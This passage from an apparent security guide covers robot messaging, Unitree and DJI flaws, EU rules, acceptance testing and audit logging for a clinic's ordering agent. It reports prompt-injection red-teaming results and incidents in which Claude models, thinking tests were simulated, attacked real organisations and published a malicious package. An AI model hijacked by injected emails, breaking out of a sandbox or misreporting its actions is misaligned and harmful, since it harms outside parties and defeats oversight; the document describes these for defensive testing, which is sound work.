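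Each robot needs its own key. If a manufacturer puts the same key in 10,000 robots, anyone who extracts it from one can impersonate any of the others.

### Securing messages inside the robot

A robot runs many programs that exchange messages. Many makers build on ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), a free collection of robot software. Programs in ROS 2 publish messages under named topics, such as camera images or wheel speeds, and subscribe to the topics they need. The messages usually travel over the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a messaging standard. Without extra protection, any computer on the same network can read the camera images or publish a speed command.

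The security extension of DDS gives each program a certificate and a signed list of topics. At the clinic, the lists might look like this:

| Program | May publish | May read |
|---|---|---|
| Camera driver | Images | Nothing |
| Obstacle detector | Positions of obstacles | Images, laser distances |
| Route planner | Speed commands | Positions of obstacles, map |
| Motor controller | Wheel positions | Speed commands |
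| Status reporter | Battery level, delivery progress | Battery level, wheel positions |

When two programs first connect, they check each other's certificates and lists and agree on a secret key. They use that key to encrypt each message and detect changes to it. An intruder who takes over the status reporter can't steer the robot or watch its cameras, and can't edit the list because the clinic's authority signed it.

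ROS 2 leaves this protection off by default. Even when it is on, its permissive setting lets a program without security files start unprotected, so the clinic should ask for the setting that refuses such programs. Surve and colleagues found that about a third of the papers they reviewed covered both attacks on ROS and DDS and defences against them, so lack of knowledge isn't the main obstacle to using the protection. The protection also covers only DDS traffic. The cables to the motors often carry simpler protocols with no authentication, so the robot needs a locked cover and a switch that reports when someone opens it.

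### Fitting security into one millisecond

Many motor controllers correct a robot's movements 1,000 times a second. That leaves 1 millisecond per cycle for reading the sensors, calculating the correction, sending it and checking that it is genuine.

Encryption with a shared secret key fits easily within a 1-millisecond control cycle. A processor with built-in instructions for AES, the usual encryption method, needs roughly a microsecond to encrypt a 200-byte message, or 0.1% of the cycle. A robot with 12 motors sends 12,000 such commands a second, and encrypting them would take about 1.2% of one processor core's time.

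Public-key signatures take longer. One may take less than a tenth of a millisecond on a fast processor but several milliseconds on a small motor controller, which would then miss its deadline every time. DDS avoids this by using public keys only when programs first connect. A robot should therefore make its connections before it starts moving.

A low average delay can hide occasional long ones. A motor loop that runs 1,000 times a second completes 28.8 million cycles in an eight-hour shift. If the operating system delays only one message in a million, about 29 cycles will be late. A buyer should ask the maker for the longest delays measured with encryption on and the cameras and route planner running. Makers can reduce the risk by running the motor loop on its own processor, over a short cable inside the locked cover.

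Wi-Fi timing is too irregular for a 1-millisecond deadline, with or without encryption. The clinic's agent should therefore send a destination and let the robot calculate its own speeds and turns. This also limits what a hijacked agent can do, because "go to ward 3" gives an attacker far less control than direct access to the motors.

### May this sender give this command here and now?

The robot has to check more than the controller's signature:

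| Check | Example of a command the robot refuses |
|---|---|
| Does the signature match? | Somebody changed "ward 2" to "ward 3" in transit |
| Is the command for this robot? | An attacker sends it a copy of a command for another robot |
| Does the token permit it? | The controller asks for a trip to the pharmacy |
| Is it fresh? | An attacker repeats this morning's command |
| Is it safe at this moment? | The command opens the cargo hatch while the robot is moving |

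The robot acts only if every answer is yes. The first four checks establish authority, and the last concerns the physical situation. The robot has to apply that last check even to a command from the clinic's director.

Freshness is harder to check if the robot's clock is wrong. A robot that loses the time when its battery goes flat might accept an expired token. To avoid this, the controller can number its commands, and the robot can store the last number in its security chip and reject any command whose number isn't higher.

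Feng and colleagues recommend hardware that blocks unsafe commands, in addition to checks in software. The clinic's robot could have a limiter in its motor drive that no message can change. Because the energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed,

*E* = ½*mv*²

a loaded robot of 60 kilograms carries 120 joules at 2 metres per second but only 30 at 1 metre per second. If an attacker gets past every login, the limiter still holds the robot to the lower figure.

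### The emergency stop

The emergency stop must work for anyone without a login, because a visitor whose foot is under a wheel has no account at the clinic. It must also work without a network connection, so its button should act on the motors through a separate circuit that bypasses ROS 2, the agent and the clinic's servers.

Safety engineers distinguish between cutting a robot's power at once and braking before cutting it. A robot that loses power on a ramp could roll away unless its brakes close by themselves. A humanoid without power may fall over, and one model, the G1 from the Chinese company Unitree, weighs about 41 kilograms. The maker therefore has to choose the method that suits the robot's body.

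Anyone should be able to stop the robot, but only an authorized employee should be able to restart it, because restarting it by mistake can injure somebody, while a mistaken stop delays the ward's work by a few minutes.

| Event | Who can cause it | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Someone presses the emergency button | Anyone | Stops through the separate circuit |
| Someone steps into its path | Anyone | Brakes, and continues when the path is clear |
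| The network fails | Nobody in particular | Finishes the delivery if its token allows, or waits at a marked place |
| The clinic withdraws the agent's permission | An administrator | Refuses new tasks and drives to a marked place |
| Someone restarts it after an emergency | Authorized staff | Checks its brakes and sensors, then moves |

To follow the fourth row, the robot needs a small, separate permission to leave a doorway and park after every other permission has ended.

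The robots should check who sent any stop command they receive over the network. If they obeyed every such message, one attacker could halt all of them at once. With this check, the clinic can use a network stop in addition to the button, but not in place of it.

### Security studies of Unitree's robots

Unitree's robots cost little compared with their competitors, so researchers can afford to take them apart. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, examined the Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. They recorded its Bluetooth and network traffic, analysed the code of its phone app, tested how Unitree's cloud service assigns owners, and connected to the robot's service ports. They found ten flaws:

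| What could go wrong | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger passes as the owner's app during set-up (two flaws) | Every robot used the same key and the same opening message | A key for each robot and a new challenge each time |
| A stranger learns the Wi-Fi password | The shared key protected it | Temporary keys for each connection |
| The app connects to a false server | It accepted any certificate | Proper certificate checks |
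| Someone on the same Wi-Fi logs in to the robot | A factory password that nobody had to change | A unique credential for each robot |
| Another app on the phone sends commands | The owner's app forwarded them without checking the sender | Authentication between apps |
| A stranger claims the robot or removes its owner (two flaws) | The cloud required no proof from the robot itself | A signature from a key in the robot's hardware |
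| Someone with a cable replaces the software | An open service port and no secure boot | Secure boot and signed updates |
| The robot gives abusive or unsafe replies | Its language model refused requests in English but accepted them in Chinese | The same safety rules in every language |

Only the last flaw concerns the AI model. The other nine are old mistakes in identity and access control that better training of the model would not have fixed.

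Huang and colleagues describe all ten as previously undocumented, but security researcher Andreas Makris had already published the shared key in July 2025. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that September that anyone within Bluetooth range could take full control of a Go2, a B2 (a larger four-legged robot), or a G1 or H1 humanoid. An infected robot could then infect others nearby. One flaw affected four products because their software has a common origin, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. INCIBE lists its severity as 7.3 out of 10.

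The researchers had first written to Unitree in May, and the company stopped answering in July. On 29 September, after the disclosure, it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and use a separate Wi-Fi network until the fixes arrived.

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) analysed the G1 humanoid's software and recorded its outgoing data for ten minutes, capturing it before it was encrypted. Every 300 seconds, without telling the operator, the robot sent servers abroad a report of about 4.6 kilobytes on the state of its battery, joints and programs. Its internal messaging system, DDS, carried sound, video and laser measurements unencrypted, so anyone on the local network could intercept them.

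The paper calls the robot a "trojan horse" for surveillance, but its evidence is weaker than that. The team could not confirm that any sound or video left the robot for Unitree's servers. Its own figures also leave a gap. A report of 4.6 kilobytes every 300 seconds averages

4,600 × 8 / 300 ≈ 123 bits per second

but the paper gives the rate to the main server as about 1.03 million bits per second. Either that rate applied only to short bursts, or the robot was sending something else that the paper doesn't identify. A longer recording could settle this. The paper also credits the G1 with having no built-in secrets, in a table that ranks it above the industry average, although its main findings include keys shared by the whole fleet. Alias Robotics sells security tools of the kind that the paper recommends.

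*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports a different weakness in the G1 a year later. Olivier Laflamme found that Unitree's cloud would release the key for a nearby robot to anyone with a free account, because it checked that the person had logged in but not that they owned the robot. Other flaws in the robot's software then let an attacker take complete control, and the attack could spread between robots. Laflamme tested this with only two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far it would spread in a warehouse.

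Unitree responded much better this time, adding the ownership check within about two months of the report and paying Laflamme $5,000. The flaws in the robot itself take longer to repair, and at the end of August The Hacker News could not confirm that any software version fixes them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). A clinic with a G1 should ask Unitree which version fixes the flaws and keep the robot on a separate network until that version is installed.

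### One owner's token and 7,000 robot vacuums

A missing ownership check also exposed the Romo, a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and microphone from the drone maker DJI. In early 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his Romo with a games controller. Using an AI coding assistant, he worked out how it communicated with DJI's servers and extracted the token that proved he owned it. The servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 Romos in 24 countries, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*. He could have watched live video from strangers' homes, but reported the problem instead.

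Azdoufal's token was valid, so authentication had worked. DroneXL (2026) explains that a central message server passed on the data from all the robots and had no rules about which customer could read which robot's messages. Andrew's gym had the same kind of fault, if his account of the booking is true.

Encrypting the connection didn't protect the data, because the server decrypted it and sent it to the wrong person. DJI had also designed the Romo to store its room maps on the device, but this gave little protection because Azdoufal could reconstruct floor plans from the live messages.

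DJI's account differs from the press reports in places. DJI states in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it discovered the problem itself in late January, before two researchers reported it, and that it found no evidence of misuse. It released fixes on 8 and 10 February. But DroneXL, citing The Verge, reports that DJI called the problem fixed shortly before Azdoufal showed a journalist thousands of robots that were still accessible. The first fix had not reached all the servers. DJI later paid a $30,000 reward, according to Tom's Hardware.

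The company also cites the Romo's security certificates, including one for ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for connected consumer devices. It doesn't say whether the robot received them before or after the flaw came to light. Either way, the clinic should test both the robot and the service behind it. As with the ordering service, staff can test this by logging in to one account and trying to open the camera of a robot registered to another.

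### What the cameras keep

A robot needs its cameras to avoid people, but it rarely needs to keep the pictures. Its software can turn an image into a short description, such as "person, 2 metres ahead, moving left", and overwrite the image a moment later. The robot then has to transmit only its position, battery level and delivery progress. A laser scanner reveals even less, because it measures distances and doesn't record faces. A delivery robot can usually do without a microphone, so the clinic should buy a robot without one or have the microphone disconnected.

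Some footage is worth keeping, for example after a collision. The robot can hold the last 30 seconds in memory and save them, along with the next 30, only if somebody presses the emergency stop or a sensor detects a bump. Suppose it drives for two hours a day, has one such event a week, and keeps saved footage for 30 days. It then holds about 4 minutes of video at any time, compared with 60 hours if it recorded everything. The robot should encrypt these clips with a key from its security chip, and the software should delete them automatically on schedule. The clinic also has to erase any remaining clips before it sells the robot.

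Redaction, such as blurring faces, is less reliable than it looks. Suppose the software finds a face in 99% of images. A patient who is in view for 10 seconds at 15 images a second appears in 150 images, and if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one image shows the face unblurred is

1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

Real errors cluster, for instance when someone turns sideways, so the true figure will differ. The software can do better by tracking each person from image to image and blurring the same area throughout. But a wheelchair, a tattoo or the name on a door can identify a patient whose face is hidden. Blurring makes sense for the few clips the clinic needs to keep, but it doesn't justify keeping more.

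People should also be able to see when a robot is recording. The most trustworthy signal is a light on the same circuit as the camera, because software can't switch it off separately. But if a robot navigates by camera, this light would be on all day and people would soon ignore it, so a second light should come on when the robot saves images or sends them to someone. The clinic should turn off remote viewing unless it clearly needs it, since live video can end up as a recording on somebody else's computer.

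Yang and colleagues classify privacy and informed consent as principles that need reworking for machines with bodies. Under EU data protection law, consent is valid only if a person can freely refuse it, and a patient on a trolley can't take another corridor to avoid the robot. The clinic will generally need a different legal basis, and it still has to tell people what the robot records, why and for how long. Signs at the entrance and on the robot can give the main points and a contact. Patients should be able to have a person bring their supplies instead. The robot should save no data in treatment rooms.

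Robot makers often want footage to improve their navigation software. Federated learning could keep the images on the robot, although the updates it sends can also reveal data. The clinic can refuse to share footage, and should check that the robot still works normally if the clinic refuses.

### Is a robot that keeps learning still the same machine?

A signature check for detecting a swapped model works only while the robot's weights stay the same. If the robot adjusts them every night, their hash changes and the check fails the next morning, even if no one has swapped the model.

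Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governable Individuals*, propose tying the robot's identity to what it may do instead of to its weights. The operator writes a contract that covers the robot's purpose, forbidden actions, authority, range of skills, type of memory and permitted bodies, and specifies who may update it and how the operator audits it. The robot's identity is the hash of that contract:

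identity = H(contract)

A separate program, like the policy check on the agent's tool calls, allows an action only if its effects stay within the contract. The robot may learn on its own within those limits, and a signed log records the changes. Any change that would widen the contract needs the operator's signature and produces a new identity. The clinic's robot could learn that the lift is slow before lunch and keep the same identity. If it learned to open the medicine cupboard, the program would block it from doing so until the clinic had signed a new contract.

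Qin and colleagues tested the separate program with 32 attempts to disguise a forbidden action. A version that checked only the names of actions let 75% through, while one that traced what each action affected let none through. This is encouraging, but the test ran in software, with no physical robot, and included a type of attack the team already knew about when it built the tracer. Even if the 32 attempts were a random sample, finding no failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9%. The guarantee also depends on the program correctly recognising every effect, which no program can do for all possible actions. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest restricting robots to a limited set of well-defined actions. They also disclose that they built the main system they use as an example.

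They also tested two simpler ideas. Training three small models on the operator's specific rule made them more cautious in general, but they didn't reliably learn the rule itself. Recognising a model by its answers failed too. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered all 24 test questions identically, so the test would miss a supplier swapping one for the other.

The contract keeps the robot's authority the same, but a safety certificate depends on how well the robot performs. A robot that passed its tests because it stopped within half a metre of a child might, after a month of learning, recognise children less reliably, even though its contract and identity had not changed. The proposal can therefore be used to confirm that a robot is the one that was authorized, but checking that it is still safe requires new tests.

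The clinic can avoid most of this problem by choosing a robot whose safety functions don't learn. If fixed components control the laser scanner, the brakes and the speed limit, learning can change the robot's route but not how it stops.

### EU rules for robots

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, deals with changes of this kind through the concept of substantial modification. A substantial modification is a change to a machine already on the market that its maker did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the maker's duties. A robot that stays within the range of learning its maker assessed in advance is therefore still the same machine in law. The clinic should ask for that range in writing. The regulation also requires an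 outside body to assess some machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning.

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027, according to a memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. It adds requirements that connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard and that the control system must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to cause one. The maker must also protect safety-critical software against tampering. Dealers may still sell robots that makers placed on the market under the old rules before 20 January 2027, so the clinic should ask which rules its robot meets.

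The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act. The Act's technical duties for high-risk AI therefore no longer apply directly to machines, according to EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational safety. The Machinery Regulation is to include AI-specific requirements instead. But Intertek, a testing company, warns that the regulation's January date stays fixed while those detailed requirements are still to come. For a time, makers will have to meet the general rules without knowing the specific ones.

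The second law is the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers most products that connect to a network.

| Date | Law | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Since 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Makers report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| From 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | New machines meet its safety rules, including protection against tampering |
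| From 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | New products meet the security requirements and pass a conformity assessment |
| Still to come | Machinery Regulation | Detailed requirements for AI in machines |

Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) gives the two dates for the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act requires a maker to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited vulnerability, and a fuller report within 72 hours. Makers report through a platform that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened on the day the duty began, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. National response teams normally share the reports across borders, but the European Commission notes that they may delay sharing for security reasons in exceptional cases.

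The reporting duty also covers robots already in use, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that it applies however old the product is, even after the maker has stopped supporting it. But the duty to repair vulnerabilities lasts only for the support period. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* describes the maker as responsible for a product's "full operational lifecycle", which a buyer could misread as a promise of updates for as long as the robot runs. The clinic should find out when support ends before it buys a robot.

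The reporting duty might not have applied to the Romo. The Act counts a vulnerability as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it, and DJI attributes the activity it saw mainly to researchers. The rules that apply from December 2027 would be more useful in such a case. The requirements in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII* cover a product's security properties, including protection against unauthorized access, and how its maker handles vulnerabilities. The Act treats a maker's cloud service as part of the product if the product needs it for one of its functions. A new robot whose server lets one customer watch another's camera will therefore break these rules, even if the robot itself is secure.

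## Testing the safeguards before trusting them

A robot that meets every EU requirement can still accept commands from a stranger if clinic staff leave its message protection off. The spending limit, key-bound tokens and email label checks also depend on settings that staff can get wrong. Before the agent handles real orders, the clinic should try the actions that its systems are supposed to block.

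### An acceptance test for the clinic

| Action | Expected refusal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the agent's token and place an order with it from another computer | The ordering service rejects it because the sender can't prove that it holds the agent's key | The service's log gives that reason, and no order exists |
| Have a sub-agent, here the robot's controller, ask for a token that covers ward 4 or any spending | The login service issues no such token | The login service's log shows the request and the refusal |
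| Order goods for €501, then for €310 and €191 on one day | The ordering service refuses the €501 order and the €191 order | The day's total stands at €310 |
| Send a supplier email with a hidden instruction to paste in the appointment list | No appointment data leaves the clinic | Outgoing email, order comments, web requests and DNS lookups contain none of it |
| Command the robot from a laptop that has no certificate | The robot stays where it is | The robot's log, and a person watching the wheels |

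Staff should pair each test that should be refused with a similar one that should succeed. An offline ordering service would also reject a stolen token or an over-limit €501 order, so staff should confirm that a €310 order from the agent's own machine goes through. They should also check the reason for each refusal. If the €501 order fails because its token has expired, the spending limit hasn't been tested.

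The agent's own account is not good evidence, because an injected instruction can also tell it what to report.

Most of the tests in the table cover ordinary software, which gives the same answer to the same request, so a few cases near each limit are enough, such as orders for €500.00 and €500.01. The email test needs far more repetition because a model may refuse an instruction in one run and follow it in the next. Staff should send the agent hundreds of varied hostile emails. They should also replace the model with a short script that always tries to send out the appointment list. If the label check stops the script, it should also stop a model that tries the same thing after an injection.

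### Reading a clean result

Suppose the agent resists all 300 hostile emails. If it fails on each with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. At that rate, 1,000 hostile messages would cause about 10 failures. The true rate may be much lower, but the clinic would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to lower the limit to 0.1%. By the same formula, the limit is 2.3% for the 129 browser scenarios in which The Decoder reported no successful attack on Claude Opus 5.

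A single failure in 300 trials raises the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. After fixing the fault, staff need to retest with new emails, because the fix may work only on the wording that exposed it.

They should also decide what counts as a failure before they start testing. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applied two scoring methods to the same 14,560 runs. The methods gave similar rates of complete success for the attacker (5.6% and 5.3%), but the rates were 7.6% and 12.6% when partial successes were included. The clinic could count separately the emails that made the agent try to send patient data and the emails that got data out.

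The formula treats the test emails as random draws from all the emails the agent might receive. Three hundred copies of one email with different supplier names aren't random draws, and neither are emails from an attacker who adapts. Suppose one wording in 10,000 always works. A test with 300 random wordings would miss it 97% of the time, but an attacker who finds it can keep using it. Attackers also learn from each refusal, so their later attempts can be more likely to succeed.

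### What red teams have found

In red-teaming, people or programs attack a system with its owner's permission. An early government exercise showed that attacks written for a specific model can succeed far more often than existing ones. In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers then used some of the tasks to write new attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on other tasks. Trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate across a set of five malicious goals from 57% to 80%.

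Public competitions bring in more attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that collected 1.8 million attacks on agents using 22 models, of which over 60,000 succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest in which most attacks counted as successes only if the agent's final reply also hid what it had done. In that contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

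Even a 0.5% rate did not guarantee safety, because attackers beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. The attacks that beat it worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as forecasts, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, and a stranger writing to the clinic would have neither advantage. The contest is more useful for choosing a model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* points out that models differed sharply and that the more capable ones weren't always safer.

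By autumn 2026, attacks collected in this contest worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind then tested a stronger attacker, a swarm of 16 AI agents that shared notes and their best attempts. The swarm had up to 320 attempts per scenario. Swarms run by weaker models broke almost none of the 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. When Argon itself ran the swarm, it broke 13 within 150 attempts and 34 within 320.

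The same swarm broke 99 of 100 scenarios against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes another test from that month, in which the same model resisted a single fixed attack template in all 1,509 episodes. By the formula above, its failure rate against that template is below about 0.2% per attempt. Even at 0.2%, 320 independent attempts would break only 47% of scenarios.

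Differences in the design of the two tests may explain some of the gap. Kurakin and colleagues asked for harmless actions, such as recording a blood pressure reading while booking a tutor, and a model that refuses an obvious theft might still carry those out. They also switched off the separate defences around the Gemini models. But a buyer who had seen only the perfect record would not have known how the model would do against an attacker who adapts.

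Anthropic's September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 shows a similar contrast within one model. Fixed attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time after 15 attempts, but an attacker trained on the test scenarios and given 200 attempts at each broke 31 of 40 coding scenarios, and still broke 18 when an extra filter for injected instructions was added. The clinic can't run these attacks itself, so it should ask suppliers for results against an adaptive attacker, including the number of attempts. It should also give more weight to the script test, which assumes that the model is already following the attacker's instructions.

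### Isolating the test

Testers deliberately try to make an agent misbehave, so a flaw in the test environment can harm outsiders. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during security exercises. Anthropic's fuller account in September added a fourth incident. The four incidents involved seven runs with four models, all in environments built by one outside partner. In each prompt, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

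Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target after it was unable to abort its task.

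In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. It took a harsher view in September. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, but still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Testers therefore shouldn't rely on a model to notice that it isn't isolated.

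Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside partners that test its models with reduced safeguards:

1. Block the internet by default. Allow a connection only to the model, and keep the keys for it outside the test environment.
2. Check the block before every evaluation.
3. Beforehand, have the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
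4. Make sure the task has a solution, because an agent that can't find one may look outside the permitted area.
5. State limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as facts about the environment that may turn out to be wrong.
6. Monitor the run live, and end it if the agent leaves the permitted area.

The clinic's test is smaller, but most of these rules apply. It needs invented patients, a fake supplier on the same closed network, and test keys that no real service accepts. Made-up companies should have web addresses ending in `.example`, which nobody can register, so that none of them turns out to exist. If the agent has to install software, it can use a local copy of the package repository. Reflection's sandboxes do this, and a separate component enforces their network limits so that those limits don't depend on the sandbox alone. Staff should first test the robot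 with its wheels off the floor, then in a closed room with someone beside the emergency stop.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. In simulated replays of the Mythos 5 case, two newer Claude models took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what these results mean for real systems. The clinic should make its test emails and records look ordinary and not label them as a test. The live monitor should also judge the agent by its actions and network traffic. One of Anthropic's monitors that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

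### Certificates for agent identity

Conformance tests check whether a product follows a standard. The OpenID Foundation certifies login services that pass its tests for OpenID Connect, the FIDO Alliance certifies passkey hardware, and a programme run by NIST and its Canadian counterpart validates cryptographic modules, including some security chips. These programmes are older than today's AI agents, but they cover components the clinic's agent relies on. For example, a certified login service should reject a forged signature. Certification does not cover whether the clinic gave its agent sensible permissions.

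The documents that deal specifically with agents, such as Web Bot Auth and the IETF's text on agent authentication, are still drafts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list immature standards among the risks of agentic AI. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues propose a practice guide with worked examples, not a certificate, and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for a later stage.

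If a seller advertises "certified agent identity", the clinic should ask which document, version and settings the tester used. A product that passed against one draft may not work with the next.

### When to test again

A passed test applies only to the combination of model, tools and permissions that the clinic tested. When the clinic let its agent answer supplier email, the agent gained a new way to send data out, so earlier results no longer showed that the appointment list was safe.

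Some changes happen without the clinic doing anything. During the tests of Fable 5.1, safety classifiers sent 23% of the runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also had to correct earlier results labelled "without thinking", because a new default in its interface had switched on the models' extended reasoning. A clinic that rents its model should ask for a fixed version and a record of which model answered each request.

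Attacks also change. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Opus 5's failure rate after 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Changes to the set-up may explain part of the rise.

With each result, the clinic should store the versions of the model, instructions, tools, permissions and rules. A program can compare this record with the running system every night and suspend the agent if they differ. The rule for retesting could then be:

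| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| The model, instructions, tools, permissions or rules change | The whole table, before the agent resumes work |
| The login service, network or robot software changes | Every row that depends on it, with the matching permitted actions |
| A month passes without changes | The email row, with new attacks |
| An incident occurs, or someone publishes an attack that fits the clinic | The affected rows, with the agent paused |

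The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend widening an agent's access and autonomy in stages. After changing the agent's model, the clinic could limit orders to €50 and have a nurse approve each one for the first two weeks.

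## Recording actions, withdrawing access and retiring an agent

Even after careful testing, the clinic's agent may order from the wrong shop. Staff then have to find out what it did and cut off its access before it does more. They can do these things quickly only if the clinic has set up logs and an off switch before launch.

### What one log entry must hold

An investigator needs to know who acted, for whom, with which permission, on which data and with what result. OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists seven things to log about an agent's permission: who issued it, which agent received it, which person it came from, what it covers and where, when it is valid, how it was narrowed on the way, and whether the service finally allowed the action. The clinic has to add the data and the result.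 Its entry for Monday's order might be:

```
{
  "entry": 48213,
  "time": "2026-12-07T10:15:04Z",
  "actor": "spiffe://clinic.example/supply-agent",
  "instance": "started-0800",
  "config": "hash of model version and instructions",
  "for": "nurse-27",
  "request": "request-3306",
  "permission": {
    "issuer": "login.clinic.example",
    "token": "order-token-5844",
    "audience": "orders.clinic.example",
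    "valid": "10:10 to 10:20",
    "covers": "create order, up to EUR 500",
    "narrowed_from": "nurse's ordering rights"
  },
  "data": ["supplier-mail-7719", "procedure-count-week-50"],
  "action": "order 5 boxes of dressings, EUR 310",
  "decision": "allowed by rule 12",
  "result": "supplier accepted, order 90417"
}
```

The entry holds the token's serial number instead of the token itself, because a thief could copy the token from the log. The `config` field is included because two agents with the same model but different instructions can behave very differently. The OpenID Foundation notes that current identity systems have no way to express this difference.

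Since the agent's own record of its actions is unreliable, the policy check and the ordering service should each log its orders instead. If an order appears in the ordering service's log but not in the policy check's, it bypassed the check. Both should also log refusals, since a burst of refused orders may be the first sign of an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding every request to delete log records until a person has reviewed it.

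A gateway that monitors the agent's web traffic is a useful addition, but it can miss some of what is sent. According to the OpenID Foundation, security tools that inspect ordinary web requests cannot read the content after an MCP connection switches to WebSocket, a protocol for continuous two-way traffic.

If an agent impersonates its user, even a detailed log will show the user as the one who acted. Members of the foundation's working group report that some insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters.

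### Hash chains and outside timestamps

An intruder with an administrator's rights could edit the log afterwards. To make this visible, the logging software computes a hash for each entry that also depends on the previous hash:

*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ*₋₁, entry*ᵢ*)

If somebody changes €480 to €48 in entry 100, *h*₁₀₀ no longer matches the entry. But an intruder who controls the whole log can recalculate *h*₁₀₀ and every later hash in seconds. Deleting the last 20 entries is even easier, because the remaining chain is still consistent.

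The clinic therefore needs a witness that the intruder doesn't control. Every hour, its software sends the latest hash to an outside timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the time:

*s* = Sign(service's private key, [*hᵢ*, time])

The service receives only a hash, so it learns nothing about patients. Anyone who later alters or removes an entry from before that moment can't produce a log that matches the signed hash. The clinic should keep copies of these timestamps on a separate system, so that the intruder can't delete them along with the entries.

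The software can also write each timestamp into the log as the next entry. Nobody could have predicted the service's signature, so every later entry in the chain must have been made after the service signed. An entry between the 10:00 and 11:00 timestamps was therefore made in that hour, even if the server's clock was wrong.

An intruder can still rewrite entries made since the latest timestamp, up to an hour's worth. The chain also does not reveal entries that were false when written or actions that nobody logged.

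Similarly, a valid signature in the log proves that someone used the agent's key, but it doesn't prove what the nurse wanted. If a hidden instruction had sent the order to a fraudulent shop, the log would still show the nurse's name, and the nurse might get the blame.

To establish what the nurse wanted, the clinic has to keep the original request, any plan the nurse approved, and a reference to each text the agent read in between. In February, Booth and colleagues asked how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and intent, and how to link an action to a person's authorization. Hash chains and timestamps do much to protect the record of actions, but how to record intent is still an unsolved problem.

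### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

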